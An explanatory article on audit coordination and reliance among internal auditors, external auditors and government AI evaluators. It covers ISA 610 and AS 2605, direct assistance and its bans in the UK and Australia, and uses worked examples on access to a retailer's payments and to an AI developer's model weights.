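# Coordination and reliance between internal auditors, external auditors and government AI evaluators

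## What do internal auditors, external auditors and government evaluators each check?

An audit is a check on all or part of an organisation by someone who does not run what is being checked. Large companies usually go through several kinds. Internal auditors work for the company and report to its board. External auditors come from an outside firm and sign an opinion, for example on the company's accounts. Companies that build advanced AI also deal with government AI evaluators, which are public bodies that test models or review a developer's own safety evidence. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States and the European Commission's AI Office. The three kinds of examiner often want to know the same thing about the same safeguard. Each can do all the work itself or use another examiner's findings in place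 of some of it. Auditors call the second option reliance.

### The three parties

| | Internal audit function | External auditor | Government AI evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to | The board, usually through its audit committee | The people who read its opinion, such as shareholders | Ministers or other public authorities |
| Who pays | The organisation | Usually the organisation it examines | Taxpayers |
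| What it may see | In principle, everything | What it needs for its opinion | What the law or an agreement with the developer allows |
| What it checks | Governance, risk management and controls of any kind | A defined subject, such as the accounts or compliance with a standard | Models' capabilities and safeguards, and the developer's evidence about them |
| What it concludes | Findings and recommendations for the board and management | A signed opinion or a certificate for outsiders | Findings for the government, the developer and sometimes the public |

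Internal auditors have the widest remit, which includes payroll systems, data centres and the procedure for releasing a new model. According to the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's main body, the board hires and fires the head of internal audit (the chief audit executive), approves the audit plan and hears the findings without managers present. Internal auditors report first to the board and management, but *The three lines of defence*, guidance from the Chartered IIA, the profession's British and Irish body, adds that they can also give assurance to regulators and external auditors.

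Not every company has an internal audit unit. The New York Stock Exchange requires its listed companies to have one, but Nasdaq does not, as the law firm Cooley explains in *NYSE Proposes Extending Internal Audit Transition Period*. Companies newly listed on the New York exchange have had one year to set up the unit, and in August 2026 the exchange proposed extending this to five years.

An external auditor answers a narrower question for a wider audience. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *ISA 610 (Revised 2013), Using the Work of Internal Auditors* (2013) sets the rules for how financial auditors may use internal audit's work. The external auditor is solely responsible for the audit opinion under this standard, however much help came from inside the company.

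AI developers have no single counterpart to the financial auditor. Private assessors report on particular questions, and certification bodies audit a company against a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers AI management. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists what developers of the most capable models already commission: tests for dangerous capabilities by METR, tests for scheming and deception by Apollo Research, tests of hacking ability by Irregular, and security certifications. At the end of 2025, the paper found little evidence that any of these outside checks covered how a company as a whole governs its risks.

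Government evaluators vary most in what they are allowed to see. AISI and CAISI have worked largely through agreements with developers, while the AI Office has legal powers under the EU's AI Act. None of them gives the equivalent of an audit opinion on the whole company.

### Assurance and control

Auditors produce assurance, which is an evidence-based conclusion about whether a claim is accurate or a control works. The conclusion is for someone other than the people responsible for the claim or control. A control is a procedure or mechanism meant to prevent or detect a particular failure. For example, a rule that two people must approve any download of a model is a control, and so is an alarm that sounds when somebody tries to get around the rule.

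To check a control, an auditor first asks whether it would stop the failure if everyone followed it, and then whether people and machines do follow it. Equifax, the American credit bureau, had risk registers and incident-handling policies before its 2017 data breach, but it had failed to patch vulnerabilities it knew about, and attackers used them. Gomez and colleagues use the case to show how an organization can pass an audit of its governance documents while its technical controls are failing.

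The IIA's *Glossary Comparison* (2024) distinguishes limited from reasonable assurance by the nature, timing and extent of the auditor's work. An auditor who has read the access policy but not the access logs can give only limited assurance that the policy works.

### Objectivity without independence

Internal and external auditors use the word "independent" differently. The IIA calls an internal audit function independent when nothing impairs its ability to work without bias, which in practice means independence from management. External auditors must be independent of the organisation itself. The IAASB says explicitly that internal auditors are not. They are employees or contractors, and their pay and prospects depend on the company whose controls they judge. The stricter sense is what matters to an outsider deciding how far to trust a report.

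Objectivity is the ability to judge without bias, conflict of interest or pressure, and an employee can have it to a degree. For example, a company might assign an internal auditor who never worked on the system under test, have the board's audit committee set the auditor's salary without input from the head of engineering, and let the auditor show findings to the external auditor without asking permission. The auditor still works for the company, but people with a stake in the result have little influence over their work. The IAASB tells external auditors to look for such arrangements as part of its formal tests for reliance.

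The Chartered IIA's *Independence and Objectivity*, which gives guidance on the IIA's current standards, treats independence as the structure around auditors and objectivity as their attitude within it. An outsider with no tie to the company may still be prejudiced, and even fair-minded insiders are open to interference if they lack structural protection. Good character alone probably wouldn't protect them for long against a determined chief executive.

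In practice, these roles also overlap. The IIA's *New research highlights increased synergy between internal audit and risk management* reports that about 32% of internal audit leaders have some involvement in risk or compliance work that they might otherwise be auditing. The IIA restated in its July 2026 *Statements of Position* that such double roles need safeguards. Its earlier paper went further, saying that when the board wants assurance about an activity that the chief audit executive manages, it must get that assurance from a qualified third party.

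### The three lines model

The three lines model is the IIA's standard account of who does what inside an organisation. Operating teams and their managers are the first line, which owns the risks and runs the controls. Specialists in areas such as risk, compliance and security form the second line, which advises, monitors and challenges the first. Internal audit is the third line, which examines the work of the other two and reports to the board. External auditors and regulators are outside all three. A July 2026 revision kept this structure and put more weight on coordination, including with outside assurance providers, as the accountant Mims (2026) explains in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*.

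An AI developer's safety and evaluation teams usually belong to the first or second line. Researchers who train a model to refuse dangerous requests, or who build the filters around it, are doing first-line work, because they operate controls. A team that tests the finished model for dangerous capabilities and can object to its release looks more like the second line. Many teams do both. The governance writer Norman Marks sees the same overlap in information security departments, which run controls and also challenge how others handle risk. He doubts that the Three Lines Model still makes clear who belongs in which line (Marks, *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines*). But a team whose results feed the company's own release decisions is not internal audit. The IIA holds that second-line roles are never fully independent from management, whoever they report to.

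Under the IAASB standard, a check by people outside an objective, competent and systematic audit function counts as one of the company's controls. The external auditor may test it but may not treat it as audit work. If the same rule applied to AI, auditors could examine a developer-run evaluation (a safety test that the company designs or carries out itself) as a control. Only the internal auditors' examination of that evaluation could replace an outsider's own work.

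Developers cannot easily solve the problem by moving safety researchers into internal audit. The researchers have the expertise, but they might have to audit controls they recently helped design, and Gomez and colleagues would want a cooling-off period first.

### Who can reach the model weights?

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, often hundreds of billions of them. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so access to them is among the first things an examiner asks about.

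Suppose a developer's internal auditors have tested who can reach a model's weights. They compared the list of accounts with access to the list of staff who need it. They also tried to open the weights file from accounts that should be refused, and checked that the logs recorded each attempt. They found three former employees whose accounts still worked, and confirmed that the security team had closed those accounts. Three outside bodies now want to know who can reach the weights: a private assessor reviewing whether the developer keeps its published safety commitments, a certification body deciding whether to issue a certificate, and a government institute worried about theft by a foreign state.

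People say that an outsider "relies on" internal audit when they may mean any of four different things.

The institute might read the report for background. It would learn that old accounts have been a weak spot and look there first, but it would still run all of its own tests. Financial auditors have to make this sort of enquiry anyway when a company has an internal audit function.

The assessor might use the internal auditors' findings as evidence. In that case, it examines how they worked, repeats some of their tests, and runs fewer of its own. The IAASB describes this as partly replacing evidence the external auditor would otherwise gather directly.

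The assessor might instead direct the internal auditors' work. The assessor writes its own test plan, and two internal auditors carry it out on the company's machines while the assessor supervises and reviews their work. Financial auditors call this direct assistance. The assessor still judges the results itself and relies on the internal auditors only for labour and access.

Finally, the certification body might accept the conclusion without checking it, and record that the company restricts access to the weights based only on the internal audit report. The IAASB standard does not allow financial auditors to do this, because they must always repeat some of the work they use. Ordinary readers do it without noticing, for example when a customer sees a security certificate on a developer's website and asks nothing further.

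### What reliance saves and what it risks

The most obvious saving is time, because a formal internal audit often takes several weeks of preparation, fieldwork and reporting, and most of the outsiders' work on the weights would overlap with it. Avoiding disruption may matter more, because every extra audit brings another round of interviews, document requests and walkthroughs for the same few engineers, who would otherwise be improving the security that the auditors are checking. Gomez and colleagues count this burden and the supply of auditors among the limits on how often a developer can audit anything.

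Secrecy matters more to an AI developer than to most companies. A full description of how the company protects its model weights would also help a thief, and each outside body that holds a copy is another place to steal it from. Internal auditors can work inside the company's secure systems without sending the evidence elsewhere. Fully outsourced auditing requires the broadest sharing of sensitive material, which Gomez and colleagues think may make it impractical for the leading developers.

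Savings like these also appeal to regulators. In March 2026, Xiao (2026) reported risk managers' warnings that the United States was replacing bank supervisors with auditors, and that this could compromise independence (*Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry*).

The main danger is a mistake that nobody catches. For example, the internal auditors might take their list of accounts from the main storage system, not knowing that an engineering team keeps a backup of the weights on another system with looser access. Their conclusion would be wrong even though their tests were careful and honest. If all three outsiders accept it, the error will appear in three more reports. A reader who compares all four will see four confirmations, although only one group did any testing.

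As a hypothetical example, suppose each examiner who starts from scratch has a one in five chance of missing the backup. Four examiners working separately would all miss it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016, or about once in 600 cases. If three of them adopt the first one's answer, the probability that all four miss it stays at one in five. In real audits, the probability would fall somewhere in between, because even examiners who work separately read the same company documents and interview the same engineers.

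Repeating the tests does not necessarily help. An assessor who retests 20 accounts from the internal auditors' list will get the same results, because the tests were done correctly on an incomplete list. To find the backup, the assessor has to ask where all the copies of the weights are and get the answer from a source other than the internal audit report.

A correct finding can also go out of date before the last outsider uses it. Gomez and colleagues point to Anthropic, which doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025, as an example of growth that can change a company's risks well before the next yearly audit. New teams need new accounts, so a test of access to the weights that was accurate in March may be wrong by October, when the government institute includes it in a report dated that month.

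## When may an external auditor use internal audit's work?

Financial auditors have followed written rules on this question for more than thirty years. The international rules are in the IAASB's ISA 610, and the United States has its own standard, AS 2605, for audits of public companies. Neither requires an external auditor to use internal audit's work. ISA 610 does not override national laws that forbid the practice.

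Suppose a retailer has 30 warehouses and requires two managers to approve any supplier payment above $10,000. During the year, its internal auditors check 400 such payments for the two approvals and attend the stock counts at 12 warehouses. The external auditor has to form an opinion on the retailer's accounts and would like to use this work to reduce its own testing.

### Judging the internal auditors

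The IAASB requires the external auditor to assess first whether the internal audit function's place in the company and its policies support its staff's objectivity, whether the function is competent, and whether it works in a systematic and disciplined way, with quality control. If the function falls short on any of these, the external auditor may not use any of its work, even with extra retesting.

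The unit's name makes no difference. A team called "group assurance" can qualify, and so can an outside firm hired to do the company's internal auditing. Staff who also have managerial or operational duties ordinarily cannot, because they have a stake in what they are checking. The IAASB gives the example of an owner-manager who monitors the business personally. This monitoring may be a useful control, but it isn't internal audit.

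To judge objectivity, the external auditor considers:

- whether the function reports to the board or to a sufficiently senior officer and, if it reports to management, whether it has direct access to the board;
- whether its staff have other duties that conflict with auditing;
- whether the board oversees decisions about their employment, such as pay policy;
- whether anyone restricts their work, for example by limiting what they may tell the external auditor;
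- whether a professional body or the company's own policies bind them to standards of objectivity.

Competence has its own list:

- whether the function has enough resources for the company's size and type of business;
- whether it has policies for hiring and training auditors and assigning them to jobs;
- whether they have adequate technical training and skill in auditing, which a qualification and experience may show;
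- whether they know the company's financial reporting, the accounting rules it follows and its industry;
- whether they belong to professional bodies that require continuing education.

A single bad answer often isn't decisive. For example, the retailer's head of internal audit might report to the finance director. The IAASB treats reporting to management as a significant threat to objectivity, but other arrangements can reduce the threat to an acceptable level. If the board sets the head's pay and nobody restricts what the function can tell outsiders, the external auditor might still accept that the function is objective.

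Strong objectivity cannot make up for weak competence, however, or the other way round. Honest internal auditors who don't understand the payment system may miss false approvals and report in good faith that all is well. Skilled ones who fear the finance director may find the false approvals and leave them out of their report. The external auditor receives a clean report in both cases. Protecting the first group from the finance director would not help them see what they missed, nor would more training make the second group freer to report what they found.

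Once internal audit meets the minimum for objectivity and competence, the external auditor can use more of its work, and in more areas, as both increase.

The requirement for a systematic approach separates internal audit from other monitoring in a company. The external auditor looks for written procedures for assessing risk, planning and documenting tests, and reporting the results, and checks that internal auditors use them. Internal audit also needs quality control. The IAASB mentions periodic external quality assessments, but only as an example of what a professional body might require of its members.

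If the external auditor's own firm supplies the internal audit service, the audit team might be less sceptical of its colleagues' work than of a stranger's work. The accountants' international ethics code calls this risk a self-review threat and prohibits the arrangement in some circumstances.

### How much of the work?

Passing the assessment only makes an internal audit function's work eligible for use. The external auditor then considers whether the work is relevant to the audit of the accounts. A review of how efficiently the warehouses use their forklifts, for example, probably isn't relevant.

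The IAASB says the external auditor should use less of internal audit's relevant work, and test more directly, when the work involves more judgement, the risk of a material misstatement (an error large enough to matter to readers of the accounts) is higher, the internal auditors' objectivity is less well supported, or their competence is lower.

Attending a stock count takes little judgement, because it only involves checking whether the coats are in the warehouse. Valuing last winter's unsold coats takes a lot, because it depends on forecasts of prices and demand. The external auditor might therefore use the internal auditors' work on the counts but evaluate the estimate of the coats' value independently. The IAASB's list of work that external auditors can use also includes tests of whether controls operate, tests of compliance with regulations, and tracing transactions through the accounting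 system.

The external auditor must make all the significant judgements in the audit. These include assessing the risks of misstatement, deciding whether enough testing has been done, and evaluating the major estimates, the disclosures and management's assumption that the company can stay in business. Where the external auditor has identified a significant risk, they can use internal audit's work only for procedures that need limited judgement. Unless the risk of misstatement is low, the external auditor will probably also have to do some testing directly.

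Even if each use of internal audit's work is reasonable, an external auditor may rely on it too much overall. An external auditor could use internal audit's tests of payments, then payroll, then stock, and end up with little first-hand knowledge of the company. The IAASB therefore requires external auditors to check whether they would still be "sufficiently involved" in the audit as a whole. It sets no percentage, so two careful auditors could reach different conclusions. The external auditor also has to tell the board how they will use internal audit's work.

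This check exists because the external auditor alone is responsible for the opinion. If the retailer's accounts turn out to be wrong because internal audit missed something, the external auditor cannot pass on any of the responsibility.

### Checking the work

Internal and external auditors are supposed to talk before the work is finished. The IAASB suggests that they discuss timing, coverage, sample sizes and how they will choose items. If the internal auditors plan to attend counts in March but the retailer's financial year ends in December, it helps if the external auditors know this before March.

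Next, the external auditor reads the relevant internal audit reports and checks whether internal audit properly planned, supervised, reviewed and documented the work behind them. The external auditor also checks whether there is enough evidence for the conclusions and whether the reports match the results. For example, if the working papers show 31 payments with a missing approval and the report mentions "isolated exceptions", the external auditor has reason to question the internal audit function's objectivity as well as the payments.

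The external auditor can question the internal auditors, watch them work and read their files, but must also reperform some of the work they plan to use. This means repeating internal audit's tests to see whether the results are the same, using items that internal audit has already examined or, where that isn't possible, similar ones. Reperformance isn't required in every area. The IAASB considers it more persuasive than interviews or file reviews and expects auditors to concentrate it where risk is higher or internal audit used more judgement.

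If the external auditor repeats several of internal audit's tests and gets different results, the internal audit function may be less competent than it looked, and the external auditor has to reconsider how much of its work to use, if any. The external auditor must record in the audit file the assessment of the function, the work used and the reasons for using it, and the checks performed on that work.

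### What do 25 matching results prove?

Suppose the external auditor picks 25 of the 400 payment tests at random, repeats them, and gets the same result as the internal auditors every time. How often might the internal auditors still have been wrong?

Let p be the discrepancy rate, meaning the share of all the internal audit tests on which the external auditor would get a different result. The probability of finding no discrepancy in 25 tests is (1 − p)^25. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

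(1 − p)^25 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 0.11, or about 11%.

If the true discrepancy rate were higher than about 11%, 25 tests would all match less than one time in twenty. With 60 tests and no discrepancy, this upper bound falls to 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 5%. Getting it below 1% takes 299 tests with no discrepancy. A single discrepancy among the 25 tests would raise the bound from 11% to about 18%.

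So even with 25 matching results, more than 40 of the 400 results could be wrong. The real number may well be zero, since the bound is only the highest number the sample can't rule out. But the check is easier to pass than it looks, because internal auditors who get one test in twenty wrong would still match on all 25 random repeats about 28% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the external auditor selects the tests at random from all the work. Auditors following the IAASB's advice will instead concentrate on the riskier areas. That is probably a better way to find mistakes, but the formula then no longer gives a bound for the whole body of work. The calculation also assumes that the repeats are independent. If all 25 come from one internal auditor's work on one afternoon, they are likely to be right or wrong together and may provide little more evidence than a single test.

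The formula also assumes that the sample is small compared with the full set of tests. If the internal auditors had carried out only 40 tests, and the external auditor repeated 25 of them and found no discrepancy, the external auditor could conclude with the same level of confidence that at most two of the 40 results, or 5%, were wrong.

A low discrepancy rate also does not imply a low failure rate. If the internal auditors report that 10% of payments lacked an approval, and the external auditor agrees on every payment, the discrepancy rate is zero even though the control is working badly.

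The bound also doesn't cover a flaw that both auditors share, like the incomplete list of accounts in the model weights example. If one of the retailer's managers knows a colleague's password and enters both approvals, the payment system records two names and both auditors mark the payment as correct. They could repeat all 400 tests and agree on every one without discovering the fraud. The external auditor would need a different test, such as asking the second manager about particular payments or checking which computer each approval came from.

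### The American standard

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its standard AS 2605 is in *Auditing Standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board*, which collects the rules for financial years from December 2024. AS 2605 resembles ISA 610 in outline but is older and less strict in form.

The external auditor assesses competence and objectivity. There is no separate test for a systematic approach, but the competence assessment covers much of it. To assess competence, the auditor considers the internal auditors' education, experience, certificates and continuing training. The auditor also considers the function's policies and audit programmes, how it assigns and supervises staff, the quality of its working papers and reports, and how it evaluates its auditors' performance. These criteria put more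 weight on what the function produces than the IAASB's competence list does.

To assess objectivity, the external auditor considers whether the head of internal audit reports to a sufficiently senior officer, has direct access to the board and reports to it regularly, and whether the board oversees employment decisions about that person. The PCAOB adds that the function should have policies to prevent personal conflicts of interest. These should keep internal auditors from auditing areas where their relatives hold important jobs, or where they themselves have recently worked or are due to work next, since someone about to join a department has a reason not to criticize it.

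How much the external auditor must test directly then depends on materiality (the size and importance of the amounts in the accounts), the risk of misstatement and the subjectivity of the evidence. The need for direct testing grows as the amounts become more material and either the risk or the subjectivity increases. For large amounts with high risk or subjectivity, the external auditor must always do some direct testing, whatever work internal audit has done. The PCAOB's examples include related-party transactions and asset values that depend on major estimates.

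At the other end, the external auditor may decide that no direct testing is necessary. The retailer's prepaid insurance might not need it, because the amount is small and a document proves the payment. The external auditor would still consider internal audit's results on the item before deciding not to test it directly.

When internal audit's work significantly affects the audit, the external auditor has to evaluate its quality and test some of it. The PCAOB lets the auditor examine either the same items as internal audit or similar ones, whereas the IAASB calls for similar items only if the auditor can't re-examine the originals. The choice affects what the auditor can find. For example, rechecking the 25 payments that internal audit tested shows whether the internal auditors recorded them correctly. A new random sample can also reveal that the internal auditors picked a set with unusually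 few errors, whether by chance or on purpose.

The PCAOB's AS 2605 has no equivalent check on whether the external auditor is sufficiently involved overall, but it too makes the auditor solely responsible for the opinion. The PCAOB also warns that evidence an auditor gathers by direct examination or observation is generally more persuasive than information from others.

The American accounting profession wrote most of the text in 1991, and the PCAOB took it over in 2003. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standards in Effect* lists seven later releases that amended it, the latest in 2024. A comparison with the superseded version in *AU Section 322* shows that they changed little of the core. Cash is no longer among the examples of low-risk items that might need no direct testing. Internal auditors assisting the external auditor may not take over steps that the PCAOB reserves for the external auditor,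 such as sending requests to confirm balances. The lists for judging competence and objectivity and the paragraphs on testing internal audit's work are unchanged.

### Can auditors use work by other staff?

Many American companies also need an audit opinion on whether their internal control over financial reporting is effective. The auditor must look for material weaknesses, which can exist even when the accounts contain no material error. For this audit, the PCAOB's *AS 2201* allows the auditor to use work by a wider range of people: internal auditors, other company staff, and outsiders working under the direction of management or the audit committee.

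The auditor has to assess the competence and objectivity of everyone whose work the audit will use, applying the principles of AS 2605 to people who are not internal auditors. As under ISA 610, the auditor should not use the work of anyone whose competence or objectivity is low, even if the other is high. The PCAOB normally expects people whose main job is testing or compliance to have more of both. The riskier the control, the more work the auditor has to do directly. Amendments to the standard that take effect on 15 December 2026 do not change these rules.

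To see the difference from ISA 610, suppose supervisors in the retailer's accounts department review 50 payments every month for missing approvals. Because they have operational duties, their review is only a control under the IAASB's rules. An external auditor who wanted to rely on it would have to test whether the supervisors carry it out and catch the missing approvals.

Under the American rules, an auditor who judged the supervisors competent and objective enough could use their results as evidence that the approval rule works, and test fewer payments. In a combined audit, the auditor can also use this evidence to assess controls for the opinion on the accounts. The supervisors' objectivity would be a problem, since a missing approval reflects badly on their own department. The IIA Netherlands' *The PCAOB monitors compliance with Auditing Standard No. 5* reports that PCAOB inspectors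 have found auditors who barely examined competence and objectivity, particularly for staff outside internal audit.

The difference is smaller for a specialist compliance team. Such a team might qualify as an internal audit function under ISA 610, whatever its name, if it has no operational duties, reports to the board and follows written procedures with quality control. The choice between the two approaches would matter at an AI developer, where teams outside internal audit run most of the safety tests.

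The international approach seems safer when the staff also run the process, because the auditor must find out how good the staff's checking is before relying on the results. The American approach also requires the auditor to assess the staff, but an auditor in a hurry can more easily skimp on judging someone's objectivity than on a test with a documented result.

### Should conformity with the IIA's standards be enough?

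In a letter of 15 May 2026, the IIA (2026) asked the PCAOB to make the IIA's Global Internal Audit Standards the benchmark for competence and objectivity in AS 2605. The IIA also wants external auditors to be able to rely on an internal audit function's external quality assessment when they decide how much of the function's work to use.

An earlier IIA paper, *PCAOB Auditing Standard 2605*, sets out the wording of the proposed changes. External auditors would ordinarily have to make sure that the internal audit function had passed an external quality assessment. Internal auditors would have to comply with the IIA's standards to maintain their objectivity. The list of competence factors would name certificates such as the IIA's Certified Internal Auditor, and the list of objectivity factors would put access to the board ahead of the reporting line to an executive. The remaining change would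 update a footnote that still cites the old IIA standards.

There is a reasonable case for some of this. Different external auditors can reach different conclusions about the same internal audit function, and PCAOB inspectors may later disagree with any of them. A common benchmark would make the decision more predictable. The savings could also be large. The IIA cites a 2025 KPMG study in which most respondents spent more than 60% of their internal audit hours on compliance with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the law that requires the audits of financial controls.

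In its third letter of the year, on 3 September, the IIA (2026) added that AS 2605 had not kept up with other standards. The international standard changed in 2013, and the American standard for companies outside the PCAOB's remit followed in 2014, based on the new ISA 610. The IIA's own standards changed in 2025. The letter also points out that an auditor who applies out-of-date criteria is complying with the rules, so inspectors have no failure to report and the regulator gets no signal that the criteria need changing.

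But a pass can be out of date, because the IIA requires an external quality assessment only once every five years, and in that time a function might lose its best staff or take on unfamiliar work. AS 2605 already allows auditors to consider a *recent* external review and to use professional internal auditing standards as criteria. The IIA would go much further and measure competence and objectivity solely by conformity with the standards.

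The external assessment may also be partly internal, because an internal audit function can meet the requirement by assessing itself and having an independent evaluator review the result. That may be a sensible way for a small company to save money. But an outsider who uses the result as evidence faces the same problem the external auditor was trying to resolve, because much of the information comes from the people being assessed.

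Even a thorough and recent assessment covers the internal audit function as a whole, while the external auditor needs to know about particular work. The retailer's internal auditors might have excellent procedures and long experience of warehouses but know nothing about the currency contracts the company started buying last year. A certificate of conformity wouldn't reveal that, or show whether somebody tested the 400 payments correctly. The IIA presents ending subjective evaluation as an advantage, but part of what it calls subjective is the external auditor's judgement about whether these internal auditors can do the specific work.

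The IIA is also an interested party. It writes the standards that would become the benchmark and awards the certificate that it wants the PCAOB to name. The proposal may still be sound, but a regulator would want evidence that functions with a pass do better work, and the two letters and the paper offer none. The IIA does accept that "reliance is not delegation" and that the external auditor would need as much evidence as before. If so, the external auditor could reasonably spend less time assessing a function that conforms to the standards, but would still have to test its work.

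The PCAOB has responded indirectly so far. Deloitte's *PCAOB Releases Update on Standard-Setting Priorities* (2026), published shortly before the May letter, lists the work the board then expected to do in the rest of the year: improvements to its quality control standard, research on technology and a project on inspections of broker-dealers' auditors. AS 2605 is not on the list. In August, the Center for Audit Quality's *Comment Letter to the PCAOB on Standard Setting* (2026) recommended priorities including fraud, auditor independence and companies' ability to stay in business, but not AS 2605.

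The board's draft strategic plan, published for comment in July, is more promising for the IIA. Ho (2026) reports in *PCAOB unveils draft strategic plan for 2026–2030, seeks public feedback* that one of the plan's objectives is closer alignment with international standards. The IIA welcomed this and suggested AS 2605 as an obvious candidate. But copying ISA 610 would not give the IIA the benchmark it wants, because a pass in an external quality assessment would remain one piece of evidence among several. It would also bring in the separate test for a systematic approach, the outright ban on using a function that fails any of the tests, and the check on the external auditor's overall involvement.

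## When may internal auditors do audit work under the external auditor's direction?

External auditors can also direct internal auditors to do audit work for them, which is called direct assistance. In the model weights example, the assessor did this when it had two of the developer's internal auditors carry out its test plan.

The retailer's internal auditors had already chosen and checked the 400 supplier payments for their own purposes, so an external auditor who uses that finished work has to assess whether the tests were good enough. In direct assistance, the external auditor sets the test, and the main doubt is about the internal auditor who carries it out. That is probably why the IAASB's rules for direct assistance focus on the individual internal auditor and don't separately require a systematic approach, which the external auditor supplies.

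### The rules in ISA 610

Paragraphs 26 to 35 of the standard cover direct assistance. Paragraph 26 switches off the rest wherever national law or regulation prohibits the practice.

Elsewhere, the external auditor first asks the internal auditors who would help whether they have interests or relationships that might threaten their objectivity. The IAASB mentions family or personal ties to someone who works in or runs the area being audited, links with the department, and significant financial interests in the company beyond normal pay. An internal auditor whose brother manages a warehouse shouldn't attend the stock count there, though she might be a good choice for another warehouse. The external auditor also judges whether each person is competent to do the proposed work, and may not use anyone who lacks that competence or whose objectivity is significantly threatened.

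Paragraph 30 then lists four kinds of work that the external auditor may not give to any internal auditor:

- procedures that involve making significant judgements in the audit;
- procedures on higher risks of misstatement, if they need more than limited judgement;
- work in which the internal auditors have been involved and which internal audit has reported, or will report, to management or the board;
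- decisions about the internal audit function itself and about how far to use its work or its staff.

The last two stop people from checking their own work. If internal audit has reported on the 400 payments, the internal auditors who tested them cannot repeat 25 of the tests as the external auditor's check. They also cannot help decide whether their department is competent. The IAASB also considers it inappropriate for internal auditors to take part in the audit team's discussions of fraud risks or help choose unannounced procedures. For example, an unannounced stock count is less likely to surprise the company's staff if one of them helped plan it. The external auditor may still ask internal auditors what they know about fraud risks in the company.

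Before the work begins, the external auditor needs two written agreements. In one, the company agrees to let the internal auditors follow the external auditor's instructions and not to intervene in their work. In the other, the internal auditors agree to keep particular matters confidential when told to, and to tell the external auditor about any threat to their objectivity. If the finance director asks which customers' debts the external auditor is examining, an internal auditor can cite the signed agreement and decline to answer, although neither agreement changes who sets the internal auditor's pay.

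The external auditor also tells the board how much direct assistance they plan to use, so that both agree it isn't excessive. The auditor must check whether they are still sufficiently involved in the audit, taking into account both the direct assistance and any finished work they use from the internal auditors.

Internal auditors generally need closer supervision than the external auditor's own staff, because they are not independent of the company. The external auditor must check some of their work against the underlying evidence. For example, if an internal auditor records that an invoice is 40 days overdue, the external auditor looks at the invoice. The audit file must include the internal auditors' working papers, the two agreements, and a record of who reviewed the work and when.

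### The shorter American rule

The PCAOB allows internal auditors to provide direct assistance to the external auditor under AS 2605, paragraph .27. They may help the external auditor understand the company's controls, test those controls, or test transactions and balances. The external auditor assesses their competence and objectivity, then supervises, reviews, evaluates and tests their work "to the extent appropriate in the circumstances". The external auditor must also explain the purpose of each procedure and ask the internal auditors to report any significant accounting or auditing issues they find.

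The paragraph does not require written agreements, questions about family ties or discussion with the board. It also does not list prohibited tasks, although it refers back to the rule that reserves the main judgements for the external auditor. An American auditor could adopt all the international safeguards voluntarily, but because fewer specific steps are required, an inspector may find it harder to show that a careless auditor did something wrong.

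The external auditor may request direct assistance even when internal audit's own work is unrelated to the accounts. For example, internal auditors who spent the year reviewing a retailer's forklifts could still help with the stock counts.

### Why some countries allow it and others don't

Until 2013 the international standard did not cover direct assistance, and it was unclear whether the omission meant disapproval. Some national standards allowed the practice and others did not. In its 2010 consultation paper, *Proposed International Standards on Auditing*, the IAASB concluded that leaving the question open was not in the public interest.

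Opponents of direct assistance worried that it would threaten the external audit team's independence, or at least appear to. The IAASB replied that external auditors could manage the risk by choosing suitable tasks and supervising the work properly. It also wanted the external auditor alone to decide whether to use internal auditors, in case companies pressed for it to save money. Under the draft, an external auditor who declined the help would not have to justify that choice to the board.

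The accountants' ethics code also caused a problem, because it requires members of an audit's engagement team to be independent of the client, and internal auditors are not. According to the project history in IAASB's *Using the Work of Internal Auditors*, the board held back its rules on direct assistance while the ethics board reconsidered the definition of "engagement team". The revised definition excludes internal auditors who give direct assistance under ISA 610, which removed the inconsistency but did not change who would do which tests.

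The UK's Financial Reporting Council, or FRC (2013), had allowed direct assistance with safeguards, but in February 2013 it announced that it would stop because the practice meant accepting lower standards of independence for some of the people carrying out the audit. It argued that shareholders generally expect external auditors to be visibly free from threats to their independence. The FRC (2013) confirmed the ban that June, for audits of periods ending on or after 15 June 2014.

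Hywel Ball, Ernst & Young's head of assurance in the UK and Ireland, disagreed. In Accountancy Age's *FRC draws line between internal and external audit staff* (2013), Ball said restricted direct assistance was reasonably common and had not impaired audit quality. Ball also expected the ban to complicate audits of companies with many locations.

Australia's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB) adopted its own ban on direct assistance in November 2013, though it believed its existing rules already did not permit it. The AUASB's *Basis for Conclusions ASA 610 Using the Work of Internal Auditors* (2013) gives the board's reasons and its critics' objections. One respondent thought the IAASB's safeguards were enough to protect quality, and another doubted that a ban would improve it. Two were concerned about costs, particularly for international groups. The AUASB answered that external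 auditors have legally enforceable duties of independence, scepticism and competence that do not bind the internal auditors helping them. It expected practical problems in relatively few audits, since anecdotal evidence suggested that direct assistance was uncommon in Australia.

Neither side has strong evidence. The regulators' explanations don't cite any audit that direct assistance harmed, and Ball's assurance about quality came from a firm that benefited from the practice. If direct assistance really was rare in Australia, the ban had little downside there, but Australian experience also couldn't show much about whether direct assistance harmed audits.

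British and Australian auditors may not use tests that internal auditors carry out under their supervision, even though they may use tests that internal auditors designed and carried out on their own. The bans can reasonably be defended as protecting what readers assume about an audit, but they make less sense as a way of catching more errors. An auditor who uses internal audit's finished work treats it as evidence from the company and has to evaluate it as such. In direct assistance, an employee of the company carries out part of the external audit itself, which a shareholder reading the opinion would not expect.

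### How far the bans reach

The British ban also covers group audits. The FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 610 (Revised June 2013)* (2013) bars a group auditor from relying on work by a subsidiary's auditor that involved direct assistance, even if the subsidiary is overseas. If the retailer were British and had an American subsidiary, the subsidiary's auditor could use internal auditors for a purely American audit, but the British group auditor could not rely on the result.

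The Australian wording is narrower. AUASB's *ASA 610 Using the Work of Internal Auditors* (2021) extends the ban on direct assistance to overseas parts of a group when the auditor examines them under Australian standards. The AUASB (2015) asks auditors to use professional judgement to decide whether evidence from countries that allow direct assistance is sufficient and appropriate.

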